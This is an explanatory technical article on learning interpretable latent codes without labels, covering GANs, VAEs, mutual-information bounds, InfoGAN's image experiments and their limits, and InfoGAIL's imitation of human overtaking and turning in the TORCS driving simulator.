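# Unsupervised discovery of interpretable latent factors, from InfoGAN to imitation and driving models

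## What it means to find a factor without labels

In machine learning, unsupervised factor discovery means finding the main ways in which unlabelled examples differ. For example, Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, used 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Each recording lasts 100 frames and contains the camera images, steering, acceleration and braking. The car passes on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, but the files don't label the side. The model has to find that distinction from the recordings alone, and then overtake on whichever side someone selects with a switch.

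### Factors and codes

A *factor of variation* is a property in which data differ, such as the side on which a driver overtakes or the slant of a handwritten digit. Data usually differ in several factors at once. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) gives the example of face photographs. Photographs of two people with the same expression can be far apart in pixel values, while photographs of one person with two expressions are close together. Sorting the photographs by pixel distance would therefore tend to group them by person rather than by expression. Sorting by distance also works poorly on the overtaking recordings. Li and colleagues tried k-means, a standard algorithm that groups data points by distance, and it classified 55.4% of the recorded moments correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

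One approach is to give the model a small extra input, called a *latent code* and written c, and train the model so that the code comes to represent a factor. For overtaking, a code with two values is enough. Several factors call for several codes, and a representation is *disentangled* when each of its dimensions changes with only one factor, such as one number for facial expression and another for hairstyle. Separating a factor from the others is different from discarding it. A system that recognises expressions could discard identity without loss, but the same features might later be needed to recognise people. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, therefore recommends separating as many factors as possible and discarding little. It also names two regularities that might make it possible to separate factors without labels. Factors tend to vary independently of one another,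 and only a few tend to change from one moment to the next.

The usual way to examine a code is a *latent traversal*, which means changing that code, holding every other input fixed and laying the outputs side by side. Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) did this in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* with a face model that had 200 code dimensions. As they moved one dimension smoothly from −15 to 15, the same face appeared at a changing vertical angle to the camera.

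### Two ways to train a generative model

Most of the methods in this field build on one of two kinds of generative model, that is, a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator G, which turns random noise z into an example, and a discriminator D, which takes an example and outputs the probability that it is real. Training repeats four steps:

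1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and run them through the generator.
2. Draw a batch of real examples of the same size.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the real examples and falls on the generated ones.
4. Draw fresh noise and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output on its examples rises.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator and discriminator to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where the first average runs over real data and the second over noise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). If some kind of picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the discriminator outputs 3/4 for it, and the generator gains by making more such pictures. When the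 two distributions agree, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the generator cannot improve further. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice training can go wrong, for instance when the generator maps too many noise vectors to the same output. A generator trained on overtaking might then only ever pass on the left.

Even a GAN that reached the ideal end point would not have solved the overtaking problem, because the objective concerns only which outputs appear and how often. A generator that passes on the left half the time satisfies it, whether the side is decided by one input number or by a complicated combination of a hundred. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) write in *InfoGAN* that it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations.

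The other kind is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). An encoder network takes an example and outputs a mean and a spread for each code dimension. The VAE then draws a random code by adding noise, scaled by the spread, to the mean, and a decoder network turns the code back into an example. Training adjusts both networks together so that the decoder gives the original example a high probability. It also penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed *prior*, normally a bell curve centred on zero, so that codes drawn from the prior will later decode into plausible new examples.

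A VAE has an encoder that infers a code from a recording, which a plain GAN lacks. Its reconstruction term favours codes that carry information, although the penalty term discourages this. But neither term specifies overtaking or any other factor, or assigns a factor to a particular dimension.

### Measuring what a code carries

To ask whether a code carries a factor one needs a measure of information. The *entropy* of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the part of that uncertainty which knowing Y removes:

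I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose that 40 of the 80 recordings pass on the left and 40 on the right. The side then has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If the code takes the value 0 on every left pass and 1 on every right pass, knowing it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Swap the two values and it is still 1 bit, since the measure depends on the grouping and not on the names. If the code has nothing to do with the side, the mutual information is 0. Now let the code be right nine times in ten, with 36 left passes and 4 right passes under one value and the reverse under the other. The uncertainty that remains is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, about 0.47 bits, so the code carries only 0.53 bits about the side. Ninety per cent accuracy is worth rather less than it sounds. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

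The calculation above requires the side, which is not available to an unsupervised method. Such a method can instead use its own samples to compute how much information the code gives about the *output*. Chen and colleagues reward the generator using a lower bound on this quantity, obtained from a *recognition network* Q that predicts the code from the output. Because the reward depends on information about the output rather than the side, a code that decides between braking early and braking late can receive 1 bit, just as a code that decides between left and right can.

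### From images to driving

An overtaking model has to act, and each action changes what it will observe next. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from an observation. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from an expert for a policy to imitate. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which treats driving as ordinary supervised learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a network, and adjusting it until its actions match the expert's in the recorded states.

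Unlabelled choices cause trouble when a policy learns from demonstrations. Suppose that, close behind a slower car, half the demonstrations steer ten degrees left and half steer ten degrees right. The single steering angle with the smallest squared error is zero degrees, which sends the car into the one ahead. If the recordings include commands such as "turn left", a policy can take the command as an input. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) distinguishes that easier case from the one discussed here, in which the demonstrations contain several valid actions for the same situation without any label.

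Cloning has another weakness, which would remain even if every driver overtook on the left. The policy trains on states that the expert reached but runs on states that it reaches itself. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because a mistake can happen at any step and may spoil all the steps that follow. If ε is one in a thousand and T is 100, the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states is 0.1, but the bound allows 10. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the policy, has the expert label the states it reaches with the right actions, adds these examples to the data and trains the policy again.

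How bad this is in general is still unsettled. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the quadratic growth is not inherent in cloning. The cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert, the same policy is used at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss. For experts whose choices are partly random, they find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. A driver who overtakes sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right may well appear random given only the policy's inputs.

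Current driving models still perform much better from states that a human driver reached than from states they reach themselves. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on junction turns. From the human driver's states, four of the models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove the car themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The models corrected most of the deviations that the experimenters introduced before the junction, so errors did not simply accumulate along the road. Small heading errors inside the junction caused the failures. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry made three of the policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

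*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016), trains the policy on its own states from the start. It keeps the GAN's two-player scheme but replaces the generator with a policy. The policy drives in a simulator and produces trajectories. The discriminator takes a single state and the action chosen there, and outputs the probability that the pair came from the policy rather than the expert. The policy then changes to lower that probability. The simulator is a black box that gradients cannot pass through, so this step uses reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the penalty. A policy that drifts off the road is therefore penalized during training, since the expert's data contain no such states.

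On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Its advantage over cloning was clearest on a simulated humanoid, where GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tried and cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one task, reaching with a simulated arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much simulator time as training the experts by reinforcement learning had taken.

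GAIL did not separate the left passes from the right passes in the overtaking recordings. Li and colleagues found that its policy drove past the other car on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. They attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one moment at a time, so a policy can match most of the expert's individual moments, from both left and right passes, without ever driving a whole trajectory as a person would.

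### Separating factors before 2016

Earlier researchers mostly separated factors by supplying extra information. Labels make this straightforward, because researchers can train part of the representation to match the label and leave the rest to capture everything else. Chen and colleagues list several systems of this type, including bilinear models that separate style from content.

A weaker form of help is to group examples that share a factor. A Boltzmann machine is a network of interacting units that assigns a probability to each joint state. The disentangling Boltzmann machine divides its hidden units into two sets, one of them for a person's identity. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) explains that, given two images of the same person, training forces the identity units to agree, so the other hidden units have to represent any difference between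 the images.

Kulkarni and colleagues extended clamping to the VAE. They trained on about 12,000 batches of 20 computer-generated faces. Each batch varied only the horizontal angle, the vertical angle, the direction of the light, or everything else about the face. In a batch where only the horizontal angle changed, they replaced all the other codes with their batch averages before decoding, so the one remaining code had to account for every difference among the 20 pictures. The network never received the angles, but its codes tracked them reasonably well, apart from an odd break where the face looks straight ahead. However, the method requires knowing which factor varies in each batch. Building such batches from 80 overtaking recordings would require already knowing the factors we want to discover.

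Desjardins and colleagues used a *higher-order* Boltzmann machine, without labels or groups. In this model, two sets of hidden units multiply each other's effects, so five units from each set can jointly govern 25 image filters. If the filters were edge detectors in five orientations and five colours, one set could come to represent orientation and the other colour. The model separated emotion from identity on a set of face images. According to Chen and colleagues, though, it handles only discrete factors, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number.

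### Three questions about a learned code

Suppose a model has trained on the overtaking recordings with a two-valued code and no other help. Three largely independent things could be true of the code.

A latent code may have no effect on the output. The GAIL policy that swung across the road also had a latent code among its inputs, but its training objective did not reward using it, and switching the code did not separate left passes from right ones. A traversal can show that a code has no effect, and an estimate of the mutual information between code and output can measure how much the output depends on the code.

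A code may strongly affect the output and still not match any factor that people name or care about. Chen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of whether an image has an even or odd number of red pixels, which is a real difference between images but a useless one. With overtaking, a more likely problem is that the code captures a different sensible factor, such as whether the driver brakes early or late, or mixes braking with the side of passing. Checking for this requires either labels kept out of training and used only for testing, or a person to judge the outputs.

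Training the same model again may not produce the same factors. Some disagreement between runs is harmless. Li and colleagues remark that the colours marking the codes in one of their figures are not identifiable, meaning that nothing in the data determines which code value goes with which behaviour, so a reader can swap them back. The disagreement is more serious if one run divides the drives by side and the next by braking, and later proofs show that unlabelled data alone can allow this. It can't be detected from a single trained model, so someone has to train again from a different random start and compare the groupings.

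## InfoGAN and the first image results, 2016

Giving a GAN's generator a latent code c alongside the noise z does not alone guarantee that c will control something visible, such as which digit appears in a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator receives only the finished picture, so it cannot penalise a generator whose pictures look the same for every value of c. The weights that connect c to the rest of the generator can therefore shrink to zero without increasing the generator's loss. In that case P_G(x | c) = P_G(x), meaning the picture is independent of the code.

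Chen and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, to test whether an ordinary GAN would use its latent code without being rewarded for doing so. They gave the GAN a code with ten values and trained a recognition network to guess the value from the picture. The guesses showed almost no mutual information between code and picture, and changing the code by hand had no effect on the pictures that they could name. They add that another architecture might carry more information by accident. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) reports such a case, in which a generator trained on its task alone, with no reward for information, still let a predictor account for 72.5% of the variance in the latent codes.

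*IB-GAN* (2025) points out that even a generator that uses its inputs may combine them, so that changing one input often changes several features of the picture at once.

### Rewarding a recoverable code

InfoGAN attaches a cost to ignoring the code. It divides the generator's input into two parts. The noise z accounts for the irregular detail of each picture, and the method places no demands on it. The latent code c consists of a few separate codes c₁, …, c_L, which the programmer draws independently from distributions fixed in advance. The generator then earns a reward for high mutual information between c and the picture:

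min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)).

V is the ordinary GAN objective, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term has a minus sign because the generator minimises the whole expression.

The mutual information is hard to compute. Write x for the picture G(z, c). Then

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x) = H(c) + E[log P(c | x)],

where the average runs over codes and the pictures made from them. H(c) is easy, since the programmer chose the distribution of the codes. P(c | x) is the probability of each code value given the picture. Computing it would mean finding every combination of noise and code that leads to that picture, and the MNIST model has 62 noise inputs.

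The recognition network Q(c | x) therefore stands in for P(c | x). For any picture, averaging over the codes that could have produced it,

E[log P(c | x)] = E[log Q(c | x)] + KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

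I(c; x) ≥ E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c).

Chen and colleagues write L_I(G, Q) for the right-hand side. For example, suppose a code has two equally likely values and each picture points to the right value with probability 0.9. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats, but if Q assigns that value a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the bound is only 0.25 nats. Training Q closes the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, and training the generator raises the mutual information.

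The average still runs over codes drawn from the unknown P(c | x), but a short lemma in the paper removes the need to know that distribution. When the generator repeatedly makes pictures from codes drawn from their known distribution, the codes that yield a particular picture x occur with exactly the probabilities P(c | x). The code that made a picture is therefore a fair sample, and the programmer only has to look up the probability Q gives it.

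The bound comes from *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003), whose authors wanted to send as much information as possible through a noisy channel. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder with the decoder fixed and improving the decoder with the encoder fixed. In InfoGAN, the code is the message, the generator is the encoder, z is the noise and Q is the decoder. Barber and Agakov show that raising the bound makes a correct reconstruction of the message more likely, and describe this as a form of autoencoder. A VAE encodes a picture and then reconstructs it, whereas InfoGAN starts with a code, generates a picture and recovers the code from it. One of the six conference reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper thought this order was the method's main advantage, because it lets the programmer choose almost any distribution for the code, including one over a set of categories.

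The bound is exact when Q equals the true P(c | x). Nobody can check that directly, but a categorical code allows an indirect check. The mutual information I cannot exceed H(c), so L_I ≤ I ≤ H(c). If L_I reaches H(c), all three are equal and the bound is exact.

A continuous code has no such ceiling. For a code drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a recognition network whose estimates are typically off by 0.1 gives a bound of about 1.6 nats. If they are off by 0.01, the bound is about 3.9 nats, and every further tenfold gain in precision adds another 2.3. Because the information term could then outweigh the GAN objective, the paper recommends λ = 1 for categorical codes and usually a smaller value when there are continuous codes.

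### One training step

The MNIST program that Chen and colleagues released repeats the following step 5,000 times.

1. Take 128 training images. The program loads their labels too, and discards them.
2. Draw 128 generator inputs. Each has 62 noise numbers, one category out of ten with equal probability, and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. Turn them into 128 pictures.
3. Run the real and the generated images through the discriminator D, and the generated ones through Q as well. The two networks share every layer except the last few. Q outputs ten probabilities for the category and one guess for each continuous code.
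4. Adjust D and Q together, so that D separates real from generated images better and Q gives more probability to the codes that went into the generated ones.
5. Draw fresh inputs and adjust the generator, so that D's output on its pictures rises and Q's guesses improve.

For the continuous codes, the program fixes the standard deviation of Q's prediction at 1, so the information term amounts to a penalty on the squared error. Q adds very little computation because it shares most of its layers with D. One reviewer described the method as a GAN with an extra branch that predicts part of the input, and asked for the paper to state this plainly. The program fits that description, but prediction alone is not enough, because the ordinary GAN in the comparison also had a trained recognition network. InfoGAN differs in that it also trains the generator to make the prediction easier.

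Q learns only from generated pictures, whose codes are known, so using it on a real photograph relies on the generated pictures being similar enough to real ones.

### Ten categories and ten digits

A code with ten equally likely values has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. An untrained Q that gives each value a probability of one tenth contributes an average log-probability of −2.30, so the bound starts at about 0. If Q always gave the right value a probability of one half, the bound would be 1.61, and at nine tenths it would be 2.20. On MNIST the bound rose to about 2.30 within the first thousand training iterations. By then the code carried all the information it could, and Q could recover it almost without error.

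That result concerns only the code and the picture, not the digit labels. The authors used latent traversals to find out what the ten categories represented, and saw that changing the category usually changed the digit. They then matched each category to a digit and used the code to classify MNIST images, with an error rate of 5%, compared with about 90% for guessing. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the category carries about 2.0 nats of information about the digit, compared with 2.30 about the generated picture. The paper doesn't report how the error rate varied across runs.

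The objective would reward a code for ten grades of stroke thickness as much as one for the ten digits. A likely reason the code captured digits is that stroke thickness varies smoothly, so images near the border between two grades are hard to tell apart, whereas few real images fall halfway between a 3 and a 4. The ten digits are also about equally common in MNIST, which suits a code with ten equally likely values. A reviewer objected that the number of categories might not be available in a real problem and asked what would happen with a different number, but the published experiments keep it at ten.

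The two continuous codes came to control the digit's rotation and width. As the rotation code changed, the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness, so the result still looked like handwriting. Training used values between −1 and 1, but the generator still produced sensible images for values from −2 to 2.

Others have reproduced the MNIST result. *InfoGAN and beyond*, a Cambridge student project by Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry, reports that the bound reached 2.3 and that the model learned codes for digit, thickness and tilt, while an ordinary GAN separated none of these. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) reproduced the result with a more stable variant of InfoGAN, but that variant scored poorly on a set of drawn shapes with known factors.

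Q could also, in principle, read the code from faint pixel patterns that a person would not notice. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* reports that, with its proposed method, a predictor explained 79.8% of the variance in the codes from the original images, but 62.3% after JPEG compression. Compression may have removed detail that carried some of the code, or the changes it introduced may have disrupted the predictor. On MNIST, the digits change visibly in the traversals, so the code is not purely hidden.

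### Faces, chairs and house numbers

Chen and colleagues then applied the method to four larger collections of images: computer-generated 3D faces of the kind Kulkarni and colleagues had used, renderings of computer models of chairs, house numbers cut from street photographs (SVHN), and 200,000 photographs of celebrities (CelebA).

| Images | Latent codes | Noise inputs | Variations displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
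| MNIST | one 10-way, two continuous | 62 | digit type, rotation, width |
| 3D faces | five continuous | 128 | horizontal angle, vertical angle, lighting, width of face |
| 3D chairs | three 20-way, one continuous | 128 | rotation, width |
| SVHN | four 10-way, four continuous | 124 | lighting, neighbouring digits |
| CelebA | ten 10-way | 128 | horizontal angle, glasses, hair, emotion |

(For chairs the main text of the paper gives four 20-way codes, and for SVHN two continuous ones. The table follows the appendix, whose counts add up to the input sizes it states for the two networks, 189 and 168.)

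On the faces, InfoGAN learned the three factors that Kulkarni and colleagues had separated with their grouped batches. It also learned a factor they had not singled out, which smoothly changes a face from wide to narrow. That factor is the paper's best example of discovery in the strict sense, because nobody had specified or labelled it.

In the chair images, changing the continuous code rotated the chair while keeping its shape. The InfoGAN paper reports that the same code value can give different angles for different types of chair.

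The street photographs are harder because they are noisy and never show the same object under two conditions. One continuous code still changed the lighting, and a categorical code changed the digits at the edges of the picture while leaving the central digit alone. According to the paper, CelebA also doesn't show any face in several poses, but one of the ten-way codes turned the head in steps. Another code indicated glasses, but only at some of its ten values. Two more codes varied the hair, roughly from less to more, and the expression, roughly from stern to happy.

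The generator could not have produced these effects by copying, since the data do not contain the same house number under different lighting or, according to the paper, the same celebrity at different angles. It must have learned something about lighting and pose that applies across pictures. It is less certain how cleanly it separated these factors. A reviewer who zoomed in on the faces noticed that the person's identity sometimes changed with the horizontal angle, and that the angles tended towards one side instead of covering the whole range.

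Apart from the mutual information curve and the 5% error, all the evidence consists of latent traversals. The same reviewer pointed out that a numerical test should have been possible for the rendered faces and chairs, because those datasets seem to come with the true pose and lighting. The reviewer asked for at least a scatter plot of the inferred values against the true ones, and said it was important to add this before acceptance. The published paper has no such plot, and its claim to be competitive with supervised methods is based on a comparison of images.

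### Which runs and settings the pictures come from

According to their captions, the face and chair figures show, for each factor, the representation from five random runs that most resembles the earlier supervised results. The stated reason is to allow direct comparison, and the choice makes sense for that purpose. But the paper does not describe the other four runs, which may have looked almost as good or may have mixed pose with lighting. For MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, the paper does not give the number of runs.

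The appendix adds that the authors used separate training settings for separate factors:

| Variation | Learning rate of D and Q | Learning rate of G | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, horizontal angle | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Faces, vertical angle | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Faces, lighting | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Faces, width | same network as lighting | same | same |
| Chairs, rotation | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 10 for the continuous code, 1 for the others |
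| Chairs, width | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.05 for the continuous code, 2 for the others |

The four rows of faces therefore come from at least three trained networks. The lighting and width rows come from the same network, which is some evidence that a single InfoGAN can separate two factors. The paper does not show one network that separates all four, although each network had five codes, enough for all four factors.

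The chair model has only one continuous code, which represented rotation under one setting and width under the other. The weight on that code was 10 for rotation, well above what the authors recommend for continuous codes, and 0.05 for width. The same code, trained on the same images, can therefore represent either factor, depending partly on the settings. Seen alone, the two displays might suggest that a single trained model had separated both factors. Neither display includes the three 20-way codes.

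The paper also leaves out most of the codes in the other large models. It shows two of the eight codes for SVHN and four of the ten for CelebA. A reviewer asked to see all of them in the supplement and asked whether they were all meaningful. The remaining CelebA codes might vary the background, the skin tone, or several things at once, but readers can't tell from the published images.

The figures establish that InfoGAN can find these factors without labels, since picking one run out of five cannot put a lighting code into a network that lacks one. They don't show how often it succeeds. Another reviewer asked whether the representations are always interpretable or whether some runs come out entangled. Later researchers did get bad runs. For example, *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019) reports that InfoGAN training occasionally separates the factors very badly and does not recover.

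The code that Chen and colleagues released covers only MNIST, so anyone who wants to look at the other runs has to rebuild most of the experiments. OpenAI archived the code in April 2026. Calvo Ordoñez and colleagues also tried CelebA and did not get the expected results. Theirs was a student project and the method is sensitive to its settings, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that following the paper's description is not enough to reproduce the CelebA result.

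### No labels, but several human choices

The InfoGAN paper says that its method "requires no supervision of any kind". This is true in the narrow sense that no label contributes to any network update, as the released program confirms for MNIST. The program sets aside a small labelled set with ten examples of each digit, but the training routine never uses it. InfoGAN therefore differs from the earlier systems that relied on labels or grouped images.

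InfoGAN depends on human judgement before and after training. Before training, someone chooses the number and type of codes. Ten categories and two continuous codes fit MNIST as a person sees it, and the paper first describes a digit as ideally having an identity, an angle and a stroke thickness, then supplies codes of those types. For the faces and chairs, someone also chose learning rates and weights for each factor, then selected runs by their similarity to supervised results. No earlier result existed for face width, so that code cannot have been selected by similarity; according to the appendix, it came from the same network as the lighting code. After training, a person decides which codes to display, orders the categories and names each code. Calculating the 5% error on MNIST also requires some knowledge of the digits, to match the ten categories to them.

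These choices provide far less information than a label for every image. A researcher can name ten categories in a few minutes, whereas labelling the MNIST training set takes tens of thousands of decisions. But choosing among runs and settings requires knowing how to recognize a good result. For the 80 overtaking recordings, there would be no earlier supervised result to compare with. A researcher who obtained a code for braking at one value of λ and a code for the side of passing at another would have to decide which to keep.

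InfoGAN's mutual-information bound guarantees that the network Q can recover the codes, and the programmer draws them independently, but neither fact requires each code to control one nameable thing. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) note in *Where and What?* that many different representations can meet both goals. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), early adopters of the method, called the interpretability of the codes "only an empirical observation" in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, though they expected it to carry over to other data.

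Bechberger and Kühnberger also suggested steering the result by choosing training images that differ in little besides the factor of interest. To learn about shape, for instance, they would use black shapes on a white background so that the codes could not capture colour. MNIST already has this property, since each image shows one grey digit on a blank background. *Information Compensation for Deep Conditional Generative Networks* (2020) reports that when the digits were coloured, the standard InfoGAN failed to separate digit identity properly without supervision. When the researchers added supervision, a classifier recognised the intended digit in 97.3% of the generated images.

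## InfoGAIL and human driving in a simulator, 2017

Li and colleagues adapted InfoGAN's information reward to driving in a simulator. Their method, InfoGAIL, adds a latent code to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Unlike an image generator, which produces a picture in a single pass that the recognition network Q can process immediately, a driving policy makes a hundred decisions in a row, and the simulator computes the car's new position after each one.

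InfoGAIL assumes that the demonstrations come from a mixture of experts, each with one way of driving. At the start of a run, the program draws a code c, which stands for the choice of expert. The policy π(a | s, c) picks each action a from the current observation s and the code c, which stays fixed until the run ends. If the program drew a new code at every frame, the policy would keep switching between passing on the left and passing on the right.

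### Rewarding a code through a simulator

InfoGAN's training can trace how each weight of the generator altered the pixels, and how the pixels altered Q's guess. A driving simulator breaks that chain, so InfoGAIL keeps GAIL's reinforcement learning and adds log Q(c | s, a), with a chosen weight, to the reward at each step. A *policy-gradient* method then estimates which actions to make more likely, by averaging

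∇ log π(a | s, c) · A

over many steps. Here A is the total score that followed the action, minus the total that a second network, the baseline, had predicted. Suppose the policy happened to steer a little further left than usual and the rest of the run scored better than predicted. A is then positive, and the update makes that steering more likely. Such estimates are noisy, because a run can go well or badly for many reasons. Li and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy.

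The other change is that InfoGAIL's Q takes one state and one action as input. Q would ideally infer the code z from the whole trajectory τ, and the review *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) presents InfoGAIL in this form, with Q(z | τ). In practice, though, processing a hundred camera images together takes a lot of computation. One state-action pair cannot carry more information about the code than the whole trajectory does, so the bound that InfoGAN uses remains valid, though looser.

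Because Q scores each moment separately, the information term also rewards the policy for committing early. Suppose a code has two equally likely values. While runs under the two values look alike, Q can only give each value a probability of 0.5, and the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69 per step. Once the runs differ clearly and Q gives the right value a probability of 0.95, the reward is −0.05 per step. Over 100 steps, a policy that commits to a side at step 30 collects about −24, and one that waits until step 60 collects about −44. The information term would equally reward any other difference visible at every moment, such as slightly harder braking under one code. Only the discriminator counters this, by penalising driving that does not resemble the demonstrations.

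The same term discourages GAIL's swing from right to left, which InfoGAIL's discriminator alone would still allow. A policy that swings across under both codes passes through the same states under both, so Q cannot infer the code from them. A policy that goes left under one code and right under the other therefore gets a higher reward.

The full objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁ L_I(π, Q) − λ₂ H(π).

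The first two terms come from GAIL and are averages over the policy's state-action pairs and the expert's, respectively. L_I(π, Q) is E[log Q(c | s, a)] + H(c), the lower bound on the mutual information, and λ₁ sets its weight. H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and including it encourages the policy to vary them.

### The training loop

Li and colleagues first train the policy by behaviour cloning. Algorithm 1 in their paper then repeats these steps:

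1. Draw a batch of codes.
2. Drive one run in the simulator for each code, keeping the code fixed.
3. Add the runs to a *replay buffer*, a store that also holds earlier runs.
4. Draw equal numbers of state-action pairs from the buffer and from the demonstrations.
5. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the policy's pairs and falls on the expert's. Then clip each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01.
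6. Adjust Q so that it gives a higher probability to the code behind each of the policy's pairs.
7. Take one TRPO step that lowers the discriminator's output on the policy's pairs and raises the information bound.

As in InfoGAN, Q trains only on generated examples, never on human drives. The human demonstrations influence the codes only indirectly, through the discriminator, which pushes the policy towards human-like driving. The information term divides that driving into groups. D and Q shared most of their layers in InfoGAN, but here they are separate networks because the clipping in step 5 would interfere with Q.

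### Cloning, critic, buffer, extra rewards and image features

The loop contains several additions to plain GAIL. Li and colleagues tested most of them by removing one at a time and measuring how far the car drove on a track with other cars. The full system's average distance was 1226.68, compared with 701.83 for the cloned policy it started from.

Cloning gives the policy a rough ability to drive before adversarial training begins, but it does not teach the policy to use the code, because nobody yet knows which demonstration belongs to which code. When Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues trained their own version of InfoGAIL in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022), they supplied random codes during cloning, so the policy could not learn to associate a code with a way of driving. Any difference in driving between codes has to develop later, during adversarial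 training.

InfoGAIL's discriminator is a *Wasserstein critic*. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and its objective is E_π[D(s, a)] − E_E[D(s, a)]. An ordinary discriminator that becomes too accurate gives nearly the same output for everything the policy does, so its output doesn't show which actions were improvements. A critic avoids this as long as its score does not change too steeply with its input, and clipping the weights limits that steepness. Replacing the critic with an ordinary discriminator reduced the distance driven to 1177.72.

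The replay buffer reduces noise in training, since simulated runs are slow to collect and each batch is small. Removing the buffer and using only the newest runs reduced the distance to 1031.13, the largest drop from removing any single component.

*Reward augmentation* adds a hand-written reward to what the policy learns from the demonstrations. A penalty for hitting other cars greatly reduced collisions, but in one failed run the reward for avoiding collisions was too high, and the car turned repeatedly to slow itself down behind the car in front. In the distance test, the extra reward was for speed, and removing it reduced the distance to 1123.89.

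The last addition handles the camera images. Each image has 110 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 66,000 numbers, whereas the largest observation in the original GAIL experiments had 376. Eighty short recordings are far too few to learn vision from, so the policy uses features from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its training used labels, though not labels for driving. The policy also receives ten numbers giving the car's velocity, its two previous actions and its damage. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, objected that this is not fully end-to-end learning from images.

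A human driver averaged 1203.51 in the distance test, slightly less than the full system, and Li and colleagues mention outperforming the expert in their conclusion. They ran that test without latent codes, so the result supports the training techniques and has no bearing on the codes. The system outperformed the human only when it was trained with the reward for speed.

### Circles, turns and passes

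In the first test of the codes, a point moves around a plane, and the policy sees its last five positions rather than images. The unlabelled demonstrations trace three different circles, and the code has three values. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the circles. GAIL produced circular paths but did not separate the three. InfoGAIL traced a different circle for each value of the code.

Vahabpour and colleagues later repeated this test and got a weaker result for InfoGAIL. They scored each of 1,000 steps from 0 to 1 by its closeness to the right circle, after matching codes to circles in the most favourable way. The expert scored 998.3, their own method scored up to 992.1, and InfoGAIL scored 766.0. For InfoGAIL, they tried a range of weights for the information term and reported the best training iteration. But they were testing it as a rival to their own method, and Li and colleagues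 might have tuned it better.

The driving tests use two manoeuvres in TORCS. *Pass* uses the 80 overtaking recordings, and *Turn* uses another 80, also of 100 frames each, in which the human driver takes a bend on the inside or the outside lane. The code has two values in both tests. Early in training, the policy crashed often and drove the same way under both values. The paths then moved apart, and Li and colleagues describe them as clearly distinguishable by the end with only a few exceptions, though they do not say how many.

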